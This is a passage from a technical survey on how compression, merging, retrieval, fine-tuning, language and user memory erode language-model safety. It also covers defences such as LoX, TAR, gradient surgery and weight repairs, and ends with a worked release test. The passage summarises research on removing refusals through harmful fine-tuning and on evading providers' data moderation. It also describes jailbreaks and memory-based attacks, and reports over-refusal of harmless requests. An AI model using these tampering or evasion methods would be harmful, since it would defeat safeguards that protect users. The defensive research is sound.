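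Measured compliance with unsafe requests can rise or fall when a model is stored at lower precision. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B complied with 14.7% of unsafe requests at full precision, 19.0% with a simple four-bit format and 11.0% with AWQ. With 300 prompts per version, chance could explain these differences. In a smaller model, four-bit storage raised apparent compliance from 56.7% to 77.6%, but it also made 42% of the responses incoherent, so much of the apparent compliance was probably gibberish.

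Measuring accuracy on the intended task does not replace a safety test. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), compressing Qwen2.5-7B to four-bit storage barely changed its medical accuracy but cut its refusals of harmful medical requests from 37.3% to 30.7%. Safety tests therefore need to use the compressed version that users will run.

### Merging

Merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one without further training. Evidence on its safety is limited. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports almost no harmful answers from ten merged pairs of safety-trained models, but only on plain requests from AdvBench, an old and repetitive test set. *AlignMerge* (2025), which used a wider range of prompts, describes a small but important set of failures, including answers that nominally refuse and then discuss the harmful activity at length. Merging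 can also restore safety that fine-tuning removed, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). A merged model needs its own safety test, even if the models it combines passed theirs.

### Added instructions

A company can also change a model's behaviour by adding instructions to the system prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested whether this makes models better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or just more willing to refuse. If H is the share of unsafe requests refused and F the share of safe ones, then

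d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means more refusals of both kinds.

Across 13 models, eight kinds of instruction changed c, the threshold for refusing, much more than d′, the ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. The average c was 0.30 with instructions to refuse and 0.55 with instructions to answer. At a d′ of 2.4, a typical value in the study, switching from instructions to answer to instructions to refuse would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and of safe requests from 4% to 7%. A test without safe requests would miss the second increase. The results for the three frontier models are based on only 28 to 30 requests each.

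### Document retrieval

Many companies connect a model to a collection of documents and insert the relevant ones into the prompt. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, asked five open models harmful questions with no documents, with random harmless ones, with documents on the same topic, and with a Wikipedia article that contained the answer. All five gave the most unsafe responses when they had the article. Ministral-3-8B, for example, answered 26.0% of the harmful questions correctly without documents and 90.7% with the article. Documents that were only on the same topic made Qwen-2.5-7B less safe but had little effect on most of the others. Responses were safest with random documents, so a longer prompt alone wasn't the cause.

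An earlier study, *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), found that the share of unsafe responses from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 7.9% even with documents that a classifier had labelled safe. The results may be compatible, because a classifier can label an encyclopedia article safe when it contains the answer to a harmful question. Screening the documents is therefore not enough, and the tester should also search the company's own collection for passages that would answer harmful requests and check how the model responds when given them.

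## Keeping safety through fine-tuning

A remedy for this loss of safety can act before the model's release, during fine-tuning, on the fine-tuned weights afterwards, or around the deployed model. Who can use it depends on who controls the weights at that stage.

| When | What the remedy changes | Provider that hosts fine-tuning | Company adapting open weights for itself | Publisher of open weights |
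|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | The original model | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| During fine-tuning | The training data or the updates | Yes | Yes | No |
| After fine-tuning | The finished weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Around the model | Prompts, responses and accounts | Yes | Yes | No |

A provider that hosts fine-tuning keeps the weights throughout, so it can act at all four points. The publisher of an open-weight model loses control once someone downloads it. The publisher can recommend safety examples or a repair tool, but, as Perin and colleagues point out, someone who removed the safeguards on purpose has no reason to restore them.

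### Extending the change made by safety training

Perin and colleagues designed LoX (low-rank extrapolation) on the theory that fine-tuning wears away a few large pieces of the weight change that safety training made. LoX enlarges those pieces in advance, without any further training:

1. Split the change ΔW that safety training made to each weight matrix into pieces ordered by size, as the researchers did to test that theory.
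2. Find the smallest number k of pieces that makes the base model almost as safe as the safety-trained one.
3. Add those k pieces to the safety-trained model again, multiplied by a factor α.

The new weights are

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + α P_k ΔW,

where P_k ΔW is the sum of the k largest pieces. With α = 1.25, the main setting, these pieces become 2.25 times as large. If a piece had size 4 and fine-tuning took away 3, only 1 would remain. LoX would first enlarge the piece to 9, so 6 would remain.

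The table shows attack success rates for a Llama-2-7B model that the researchers had safety-trained on 65,600 examples. The last column is for a different remedy, mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

| Fine-tuning data | No remedy | LoX | Safety examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| Ten examples that change the assistant's identity | 84.3% | 42.3% | 14% |
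| 100 openly harmful examples | 63% | 9% | 57% |

LoX reduced the attack success rate by 11 to 54 percentage points. It hardly affected what the model learned, since accuracy on school mathematics was 36.5% with LoX and 37.1% without it.

LoX worked less well on other models. On a copy of Llama trained on only 22,500 safety examples, it cut the rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca from 69% to 56%, but raised the rate after fine-tuning on the identity examples from 69.3% to 81.3%. On two versions of Mistral-7B, it lowered the rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca by only three points. Too large an α makes a model produce nonsense, and the researchers had to reduce α to 0.5 for one of the Mistral versions. Amplifying safety training could well increase over-refusal, so a developer should measure over-refusal before release.

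A company adapting an open model can itself apply LoX if the publisher has released both the base and the safety-trained weights. But releasing the base weights also lets an attacker start from the base model, which never had the safeguards.

### Training on natural safe answers

Zhang and colleagues' method, NEST, changes the safety training itself by replacing stock refusals with safe answers that discuss the particular request. The researchers generated these answers by asking an existing assistant model to analyse how and why each request was harmful, then removed malformed answers and checked samples from every category of harm. For preference training, they instead drew 50 answers to each request from the model being trained. They used one model to score the answers for helpfulness and another for harmfulness, and marked an answer that did well on both as the better one.

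These are the natural answers that were compared with fixed refusals two sections ago. After harmless fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 58.7% of requests with NEST and 74.8% with fixed refusals, so most answers were harmful either way. Fixed refusals are also a weak baseline. Training on the assistant model's ordinary responses to harmful requests gave a rate of 63.8%, so NEST beat this simpler method by only 5 points. The gap was 3 points for Mistral and 8 for Llama-3-8B.

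With preference training the gains were smaller still, between 2 and 4 points on three models. Mistral's harmful answers rose from almost none to 71.3% with NEST and 75.4% without it. NEST also had less effect on the amount of usable harmful detail. On Llama-3-8B, a judge found such detail in 20.8% of responses with NEST, 23.5% with fixed refusals and 27.5% from an uncensored model. Over-refusal was about the same with NEST as with fixed refusals. Natural answers are therefore a sensible default for safety data, although they don't keep a model safe through fine-tuning.

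### Simulating tampering

Another approach trains the model to resist harmful fine-tuning. In a method called TAR, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, measures how unsafe the copy becomes, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. The developer repeats this many times, training the model on ordinary tasks in between to keep it useful.

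Hossain and colleagues tested the hardened version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from the previous section, which TAR's developers had released and which had lost more than half of its MMLU-Pro score before any tampering. About 8 points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves, it lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average harm score after malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 but had no effect on the other two models they tried.

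### Filtering the pretraining data

Besides trying to preserve a model's refusals, developers can limit what it knows by removing dangerous material from the text used to train the base model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained without text on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The models kept their general abilities but did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. This remained true after up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text.

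Later work supports this result. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Rathi and Radford, among others, found that filtering resists tampering better and takes orders of magnitude more fine-tuning compute to undo. According to the paper, nobody had yet tested how well filtering resists tampering in models trained on biological sequences, although developers already rely on filtering for these models. For example, Evo 2's training data leave out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes plants and animals, including humans). Other researchers have improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes.

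Filtering has narrower uses than refusal training. It can protect against harms that require specialised knowledge, but not against those that don't, such as threatening messages. It also can't remove knowledge from an existing model, so the developer has to decide to filter before pretraining. A filtered model may still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt, as the experiments with document retrieval suggest.

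### Adding safety examples and selecting data

The simplest way to preserve safety during fine-tuning is to add harmful requests with safe answers to the training data. In the LoX comparison, making these examples 2.5% of the data kept the attack success rate at or below 4% on all three harmless datasets. The rate was 57% with openly harmful data, but that test used only three safety examples, so it is weak evidence about how well more would work.

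Data selection leaves out fine-tuning examples that would damage safety. SEAL gives each example a weight, trains on the weighted data, and adjusts the weights to favour examples that keep the model's safe answers probable. It requires a set of safety examples to measure how probable those answers are.

*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) compared these two remedies with several others. The table shows results after fine-tuning on school mathematics, with attack success rates averaged over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. SafeDelta keeps only selected weight changes from fine-tuning and then compensates for the remaining loss of safety. WSR-Tune and RESTA are explained below.

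| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat, attack success | Task accuracy | Qwen-2.5-7B, attack success | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.8% | 41.2% | 3.6% | 67.3% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 13.6% | 38.4% | 6.7% | 67.7% |
| Data selection (SEAL) | 12.8% | 38.9% | 4.3% | 70.1% |
| Reparameterisation (WSR-Tune) | 6.9% | 39.0% | 2.7% | 70.8% |
| Safety vector added afterwards (RESTA) | 10.6% | 36.9% | 1.8% | 66.9% |
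| Selected changes corrected afterwards (SafeDelta) | 5.6% | 19.8% | 3.8% | 66.9% |

Safety examples made Llama safer but made Qwen less safe and raised Gemma-2-9B's rate from 5.4% to 8.5%. One possible reason is that newer models already give better refusals than those in the added examples. A developer can check this by using the model's own safe answers instead. Index SLM's developers used such answers in preference training. Task accuracy also belongs in the comparison, because SafeDelta had the lowest attack success rate on Llama but more than halved accuracy.

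### Restricting the updates

A developer can also train on all the new data but block the part of each update that would harm safety. At every training step, the gradient shows how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares the gradient for the new task, g_task, with the gradient for a set of safety examples, g_safe. If their dot product is negative, progress on the task would increase the safety loss, so the method removes the conflicting part:

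g′ = g_task − [(g_task · g_safe) / (g_safe · g_safe)] g_safe.

If the dot product isn't negative, g′ is g_task. The final step uses g′ + ρ g_safe, where ρ sets how strongly training also improves safety.

Suppose that a model has only two weights, with g_task = (2, −6) and g_safe = (1, 2). The dot product is 2 − 12 = −10, so the gradients conflict. Since g_safe · g_safe = 5, the corrected gradient is

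g′ = (2, −6) − (−10/5) × (1, 2) = (4, −2).

Its dot product with g_safe is 4 − 4 = 0, so a small step along it leaves the safety loss unchanged. However, the correction slows learning. For the same small step size, the task loss would fall in proportion to g_task · g_task = 40 without the correction and g_task · g′ = 20 with it. With ρ = 0.5, the final gradient is (4.5, −1). The task loss then falls more slowly still, in proportion to 15, but the step also improves safety.

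Conflicts of this kind seem to be common. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that gradients for harmless tasks, including mathematics and coding, mostly point against the safety gradient. It also reports that safety depends on a few dominant gradient directions. If so, removing them from the updates might reduce a real model's progress by much less than half, because it can still learn in billions of other directions. But Ponkshe and colleagues found that the main directions of safety training also carry much of what a model learns about mathematics, so the reduction will depend on the task. The relevant directions also shift as the weights change, so the developer has to keep recalculating them.

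Kim and colleagues' method, WSR-Tune, calculates directions only once. Suppose that safety depends on the sum of two weights. Freezing one weight protects the sum only partly, because training can still change the other. If the developer rotates the axes so that one coordinate measures the sum and the other the difference, freezing the first coordinate protects safety completely, and training can still change the second to learn the task. WSR-Tune rotates the axes for each weight matrix, using activations from safety examples to choose the new ones. It then freezes the 10% of coordinates to which the safety loss is most sensitive.

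Rotating the coordinates added less than the headline results suggest. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing the most important weights in the original coordinates already lowered the attack success rate from 20.8% to 9.2%, with 40.4% accuracy. Rotating the coordinates lowered it further to 6.9%, but accuracy fell to 39.0%. The method also helped when combined with safety examples, reducing the attack success rate from 13.6% to 9.5% for this model and from 5.8% to 2.9% for the 13B version, with slightly higher accuracy.

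Protecting the wrong parts of a model during fine-tuning can leave it less safe than ordinary fine-tuning would. In the same comparison, a method that protects individual neurons linked to safety left Llama-3.1-8B with an attack success rate of 54.4%, compared with 9.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues mainly measured attack success by looking for stock refusal phrases, but they report that WSR-Tune kept its advantage when a model judged the answers.

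### Repairing the finished weights

Repair suits a company that has already fine-tuned a model or has downloaded someone else's version. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) edits the small matrices that LoRA adds to a model. For each layer, it projects the LoRA update onto the directions in which the safety-trained weights differ from the base weights. If the projected update differs too much from the original, it replaces the original. This replacement was needed in about 11% of layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that the method needs no data or extra training, but someone has to set the threshold for replacing an update. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which presents a rival repair based on merging selected layers, tried thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 when comparing the two methods.

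Hsu and colleagues report that after fine-tuning on purely harmful data, Safe LoRA kept Llama about as safe as the original. It is less clear why the method works. It treats updates in the directions of V as safe, yet Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful updates had more effect in such directions than in random ones. If V is square and has full rank, the exact projection leaves every update unchanged. Hsu and colleagues' faster approximation scales updates by different amounts in different directions, so some of the benefit may come from shrinking the updates.

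RESTA adds a safety vector to the fine-tuned weights. The developer makes an unsafe copy of the original assistant, subtracts its weights from the assistant's, and adds a fraction of the difference to the fine-tuned model. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared RESTA with their own method, SDA, which finds a direction in the activations. They calculate it in the original assistant, by comparing harmful and harmless prompts as in the language studies, and scale it to a vector v of length 1. They then change selected weight matrices W by

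ΔW = λ v (vᵀW).

This increases the part of a layer's output that lies along v by a fraction λ, which is set to 0.2 for small models. Calculating v for these models takes one or two minutes on one graphics processor, and the same patch can be applied to every model fine-tuned from that assistant.

Han and Takahashi tested the patch on publicly available models. The table shows average scores for eight models derived from Llama-3.2-1B, on a scale where 100 is best.

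| Model | Safe on harmful requests | Safe on cyber misuse | Accepts harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| With SDA | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 |

Both repairs made the models safer than the original assistant on harmful requests. SDA improved safety more, while RESTA reduced over-refusal slightly, and their averages over the four scores were equal. The eight models include the base model from before assistant training, which raises the average loss of safety to be repaired from about 3 points to 5.

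These differences are uncertain because all three model judges agreed on only 22.4% of the responses, and relying on a single judge could turn a measured safety gain into a loss. Han and Takahashi didn't test attacks adapted to the patched models.

SDA can also worsen a problem that fine-tuning has caused. Four models derived from Qwen3-1.7B were on average as safe as the original, but their acceptance of harmless requests had fallen from 46.4 to 26.3. SDA lowered it further, to 24.4. On four versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, SDA raised safety by 5.6 points but lowered acceptance by 7.6. RESTA can also harm a model. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, it barely reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's task accuracy but lowered Gemma-2-9B's from 69.8% to 57.9%. Before using either repair, a company should check what kind of damage fine-tuning has done to its model.

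### Controls at fine-tuning services

A provider that hosts fine-tuning can screen the customer's data before training. This stops careless uploads of openly harmful examples, but it can't prevent the loss of safety that harmless data can cause, because there is nothing to remove. Hossain and colleagues also cite studies in which attackers designed training data that didn't trigger the providers' moderation. Some hid the harmful behaviour in the data, and others mixed a small share of harmful examples into harmless ones.

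Even an accurate filter can miss enough harmful examples to weaken a model's refusals. If 200 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples are harmful and the filter catches 90% of them, 20 remain. Qi and colleagues needed only ten to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. They didn't mix those ten with harmless examples, so the 20 might do less damage in a mostly harmless dataset, but the provider can't assume they would do none.

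Before making any fine-tuned model available, the provider should therefore also test it with the harmful and harmless prompts described in the previous section. If the model fails, the provider can repeat the training with safety examples, repair the weights or refuse to serve the model. A test can miss behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger, so the classifiers and account monitoring that protect the provider's other models also have to cover the customer's fine-tuned model.

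### Why most pre-release defences fail in TamperBench

LoX's results look much better than TamperBench's, in which no defence withstood full-strength attacks. TamperBench didn't test LoX, NEST or filtered pretraining data, so it doesn't show that they would fail. But three differences in method explain much of the contrast, and most papers that introduce a defence differ from TamperBench in the same ways.

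One factor is how hard the attacker trains. TamperBench tries 40 settings for each attack and keeps the most damaging, while a typical defence paper tries one or a few. To measure the difference, Hossain and colleagues ran a weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, and tuned two defences against it. Booster, another method that simulates harmful training, cut Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07, and a version of TAR cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 0.39 to 0.22. Every defended model scored at least 0.82 under the full-strength attack.

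LoX shows a similar pattern even with harmless data. In the main test, the attack success rate after training on Dolly was 7%. When Perin and colleagues trained longer and at a higher learning rate, the most helpful LoX model had a rate of 33%, compared with 60% for the most helpful model without LoX.

How well a defence works also depends on the attack. LoX held the rate to 9% after training on openly harmful examples but only to 42.3% after training on the identity examples, and an attacker can choose whichever works better. TamperBench allows for this by reporting the worst result across its attacks.

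Studies also differ in how they measure harm and usefulness. Two of the defences that Hossain and colleagues tested, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, no better than guessing. With these defences, average harm scores after malicious tampering were still at least 0.70. A paper that reported a small drop in harmful answers, but not the loss of usefulness, could present such a damaged model as a success.

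Defences tend to withstand less fine-tuning in independent tests than in their developers' own. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best withstood several hundred. *Deep Ignorance*'s figure of 10,000 steps comes from the developers' own tests, so it needs independent testing too. There is more reason to expect data filtering to last, however, because an attacker must teach the model what it never learned.

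### Choosing remedies for each situation

Accidental loss of safety is much easier to reduce than deliberate removal, because the person training the model wants to keep the safeguards. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own use should start by adding safety examples, preferably with natural answers, and compare the result with ordinary fine-tuning. If the model still loses too much safety, the company can restrict the updates or try a repair such as RESTA or SDA. WSR-Tune has the best published balance of safety and task accuracy, but its developers ran the comparison, so the company should test the method on its own task.

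Someone who downloads a model that a stranger fine-tuned has fewer choices, because they may not know the training data and settings. A repair patch is worth trying if the model answers too many harmful requests, but not if its main problem is refusing harmless ones.

A hosting provider has to plan for both careless and malicious customers. It should add its own safety examples to every training run, since customers may not, and keep control of the weights and the final test. Data screening is useful as one of several safeguards, but it is too easy to evade to be the main one.

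LoX and natural safe answers may help honest developers who adapt an open-weight model, but neither has been shown to stop a determined attacker. If the model could learn something highly dangerous from its pretraining data, the most promising protection is to filter that data, which must be done before training. For all other harms, the publisher should assume that someone will remove the refusals.

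## Testing combined changes and deciding on release

A model can pass one test in Portuguese, another with stored memories and a third after fine-tuning, and still fail when a Portuguese speaker with stored memories uses the fine-tuned version. Suppose the developer accepts an unsafe-response rate of up to 5%, the baseline rate is 2%, and each change alone raises it to 4%. The model passes all three tests, but if the increases add up, the rate with all three changes is 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8%.

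Changes can also make each other worse. The interaction between two changes is the part of their combined effect that remains after adding up their separate effects:

interaction = R(both) − R(first) − R(second) + R(neither).

Suppose the rate is 2% at baseline, 4% in another language, 10% under an adversarial prompt and 25% with both. Adding the two separate effects to the baseline gives 2 + 2 + 8 = 12%, so the interaction is 25 − 12 = 13 percentage points.

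Testers should report all four rates, because the size of an interaction depends on whether the effects are added or multiplied. In this example, the language doubles the rate and the adversarial prompt multiplies it by five. Multiplying the effects predicts a combined rate of 20%, which is much closer to the actual 25% than the prediction from adding them. The interaction also combines the sampling errors of four rates, so with a separate sample of 250 prompts for each rate, its margin of error here is about 7 points either way.

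### Fine-tuning in one language

The best evidence on combined changes concerns fine-tuning and language. In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful examples in a single language, then tested them in nine. This weakened safety in all nine languages. After fine-tuning in English, Qwen-2's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 50.8% in English and from 9.0% to 40.0% in Bengali.

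The interaction for Bengali is 40.0 − 50.8 − 9.0 + 0 = −19.8 points. It is negative because fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers less in Bengali than in English, but the fine-tuned model still gave harmful answers to 40% of the Bengali requests.

Safety seems to depend on many of the same weights in different languages. For each language, Poppi and colleagues identified the 20% of weights whose changes during harmful fine-tuning mattered most for responses to harmful requests. In Qwen-2 fine-tuned in English, the English and Bengali sets overlapped by 67.7%, compared with 20% expected by chance. Copying only the changes shared across languages into the original model raised its rate of harmful responses in Bengali to 29.8%.

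Freezing these shared weights did not prevent the damage, because harmful training changed other weights with a similar effect. A developer therefore can't rely on freezing a fixed set of weights to stop a malicious customer, although freezing may still help when the training data is harmless.

Harmless training data can produce similar problems. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, translated 1,000 everyday examples into eight languages and fine-tuned small models on each version. They measured how often the models complied with 440 unsafe requests, in English and in the language of the training data. The table shows results for the milder of two training settings, with the interaction calculated from the published rates.

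| Model and training language | English, before | English, after | Training language, before | Training language, after | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, Portuguese | 30.2% | 36.8% | 17.7% | 42.5% | +18.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B, Hindi | 30.2% | 44.8% | 16.6% | 43.3% | +12.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Portuguese | 34.5% | 42.1% | 13.2% | 25.9% | +5.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi | 34.5% | 43.0% | 23.0% | 25.3% | −6.2 |

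A company that fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B on Portuguese data and tested it only in English would see compliance rise by 6.6 points but miss a rise of 24.8 points in Portuguese. Under the stronger training setting, the interaction fell to 0.8 points, but only because compliance had risen to 72.0% in English and 60.3% in Portuguese. Release limits therefore have to apply to the compliance rate under the combined changes, not to the interaction.

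An English test can make a fine-tuned model look safer when it has become less safe in another language. After training in other languages, Gemma-3-4B generally complied with fewer unsafe requests in English, but the version trained in Portuguese complied with four times as many Portuguese ones as before fine-tuning. Hawkins and colleagues found no consistent relationship between changes in knowledge scores, a measure of general ability, and changes in compliance.

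The models in the main experiments had at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more stable. The researchers also machine-translated answers into English before an automated judge scored them, which may have distorted comparisons between languages. Comparing scores within one language before and after fine-tuning should be more reliable.

### Jailbreaks combined with other changes

There is less evidence on jailbreaking fine-tuned models. Hossain and colleagues found that training a model on harmful examples in the style of jailbreaks was typically the most damaging kind of tampering, but such training is deliberate sabotage. Kim and colleagues studied harmless fine-tuning in their comparison of remedies, but they averaged plain requests and jailbreaks into one rate, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning made the jailbreaks themselves more effective.

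A few studies have combined jailbreaks with user context. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* reports results on 176 tasks, with and without a simple jailbreak, for users who did or didn't disclose a mental health condition. The harm score measures how fully the model carried out a harmful task, from 0 to 100%. Without the jailbreak, a biography with the disclosure lowered DeepSeek 3.2's score from 38.9% to 29.2%. With the jailbreak, the score stayed above 83% for every kind of user, and the model never refused. The biography's effect was more than 7 points smaller with the jailbreak than without it, so the jailbreak removed most of the extra caution.

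The direction of the effect varied between models. Under the jailbreak, the same biography lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score from 55.9% to 43.8% but raised Gemini 3 Pro's from 22.8% to 27.7%. Without the jailbreak, it lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score by less, from 51.8% to 45.1%. Many of the differences between user profiles were small and not statistically significant after correction, and newer models have replaced all of these models. The results still give developers good reason not to rely on a model's caution towards certain users as a defence against attackers.

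But stored memories can also make harmful requests more likely to succeed. Guo and colleagues fitted harmful requests to users' lives, and these requests succeeded unusually often only when the system had memories. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes how an attacker could exploit memory by giving an assistant a harmless-looking background that later makes a harmful request seem justified, so that the request itself needs no jailbreak. Testers should therefore treat memory both as an ordinary difference between users and as something an attacker can control.

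Language and jailbreaks also interact. Lee and colleagues found that the effect of using Korean on open models changed direction when they removed the jailbreak wording.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 that combine user context with fine-tuning are rarer still. In a related experiment, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) trained models on answers rewritten to sound more caring without changing the facts. The models became less reliable and more sycophantic. A developer of a companion app would need to know whether these changes affect vulnerable users most. Published tests that change the user, the prompt and the weights together are hard to find, so developers have to run their own.

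### Choosing which combinations to test

The number of responses needed to test every combination of changes grows quickly. Eight user conditions, six prompt conditions and three sets of weights make 8 × 6 × 3 = 144 combinations, or 36,000 responses at 250 prompts each. Changing one factor at a time requires only a baseline and 7 + 5 + 2 = 14 changed conditions, or 3,750 responses across all 15, but it doesn't measure interactions between factors.

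Software testers often compromise by covering every pair of settings at least once. Here that takes 48 combinations and 12,000 responses, because there are 48 pairs of user and prompt conditions and the three sets of weights can be distributed across them without adding combinations. *TestifAI* (2026) explains that this approach assumes most failures involve only a few factors. *M³-Test* (2026), which covers models that answer questions about images, warns that a model can pass a reduced set of tests and still fail on combinations that were left out.

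For most developers, I think two stages are better. The first consists of the 15 conditions. In the second, the tester chooses about a dozen combinations:

- those that will be most common in use, such as the main second language with memories switched on;
- those in which a harmful answer would do the most damage, such as a request about self-harm from a teenager;
- the worst user condition from the first stage with the worst prompt condition;
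- two or three picked at random.

Twelve combinations add 3,000 responses, bringing the total to 6,750, less than a fifth of the full grid. Most of the combinations should use the weights that the company will deploy. The random picks matter because, as *RACC* (2026) points out, complex attacks often exploit uncommon combinations. The tester also shouldn't rule out a condition that had no effect in the first stage, because it may matter only in combination with another.

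By the sample-size rules given earlier, 250 prompts are enough to find large failures but not to confirm a low failure rate. The combinations on which the release decision depends need more prompts.

### When remedies conflict

Fixing one failure can cause another. A stricter filter may block more attacks, but its extra false alarms can fall mainly on one group, such as people who write in a language it handles poorly. Caution towards a group can also hurt its members more than it protects anyone. Claude Opus 4.5's harm score fell from 5.5% to 4.4% when it was given a biography that disclosed a mental health condition, but its score on harmless tasks fell from 59.5% to 44.6%. In a smaller test on three models, disclosing a physical disability or chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect, so the caution may be specific to mental health.

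Giving models personal information made their advice safer for the vulnerable clients in Kempermann and colleagues' experiment, but it also made models more willing to answer harmful requests. A system could try to get only the benefit by first judging the request without its memories of the user, then retrieving them if it decides to answer. It would still need a second check that sees the memories, because some answers are dangerous only for a particular person. This design is untested, and two checks would probably refuse more harmless requests than one.

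Repairs after fine-tuning can make a model less useful. In one experiment by Hsiung and colleagues, a defence that adds safety examples cut harmful answers from 32.3% to 3.7% but lowered the usefulness score from 5.96 to 5.26. With some other safety datasets, the same defence did not lower usefulness. A repair may also work only in the language it was designed for. According to *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026), most earlier methods for preventing damage from fine-tuning either covered one language or ignored language altogether. A developer should therefore add one remedy at a time and recheck every limit after each one.

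### A worked release decision

Suppose a chain of pharmacies fine-tunes an open-weight model to answer customers' questions in English and Portuguese. The assistant will also remember earlier chats. Before testing, the company sets four limits, the first three of which apply to each group of users separately. The model meets a limit only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below it. With 600 harmful requests and a limit of 3%, the model can give at most 9 harmful answers, even though 3% of 600 is 18. All the numbers here are invented.

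| Failure | Limit | Failures allowed | First version | First repair | Second repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to plain requests, worst group | 3% | 9 of 600 | 31 | 7 | 8 |
| Harmful requests answered within ten adversarial attempts, worst group | 10% | 11 of 200 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Harmless requests refused, worst group | 8% | 21 of 400 | 13 | 29 | 17 |
| Wrong answers to pharmacy questions | 10% | 81 of 1,000 | 58 | 66 | 71 |

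The first version fails for Portuguese speakers with memories, who get 31 harmful answers. English speakers get 5 without memories and 8 with them, and Portuguese speakers without memories get 7. The interaction is 31 − 8 − 7 + 5 = 21 answers, or 3.5 percentage points. If the company had tested Portuguese and memories only one at a time, the model would have passed.

The company adds safety examples in Portuguese, some with harmless memories in the prompt, and fine-tunes the original model again. It then repeats the whole test with new prompts. Harmful answers fall to 7 in the worst group, but the assistant now refuses 29 of 400 harmless requests from customers whose memories mention depression, including questions about hay fever tablets. The company adds full answers to such questions to the training data and trains once more. This version stays within every limit but gives 13 more wrong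 answers to pharmacy questions than the first version.

Repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely. A version whose true rate of harmful answers in one group is exactly 3% would have about a 1.5% chance of meeting the limit for that group in one test, but a more than 4% chance of meeting it in at least one of three. A company that needs many rounds should run a larger final test. If the repairs had kept failing, the pharmacy could have released the assistant without memories in Portuguese. That version would have been worse for Portuguese speakers, but it had met the limit for harmful answers.

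After release, reading a random sample of chats would reveal little about harmful answers. If one chat in 500 contains a harmful request and the assistant answers 1.5% of those harmfully, 10,000 chats will contain about 20 harmful requests and probably no harmful answer. The pharmacy therefore needs to keep sending its own test prompts and have people review the chats that its guard model flags, along with a sample of the others. It should also monitor:

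- refusals and complaints about them, separately for each language and with and without memories;
- the share of customers in each combination, since a rare one may become common;
- the length of stored histories, which will be nearly empty at launch but may hold hundreds of memories a year later;
- new jailbreaks, and the time from the first successful use to the fix.

The company should repeat the full test when it changes the guard model or the memory software, as it should after any other update. It should also decide before launch which results will make it switch off memories or withdraw the assistant, and who has the authority to do so. For example, if there are 10 or more harmful answers in any group of 600, the company could switch off memories for that group the same day and keep them off until a repaired version passes.
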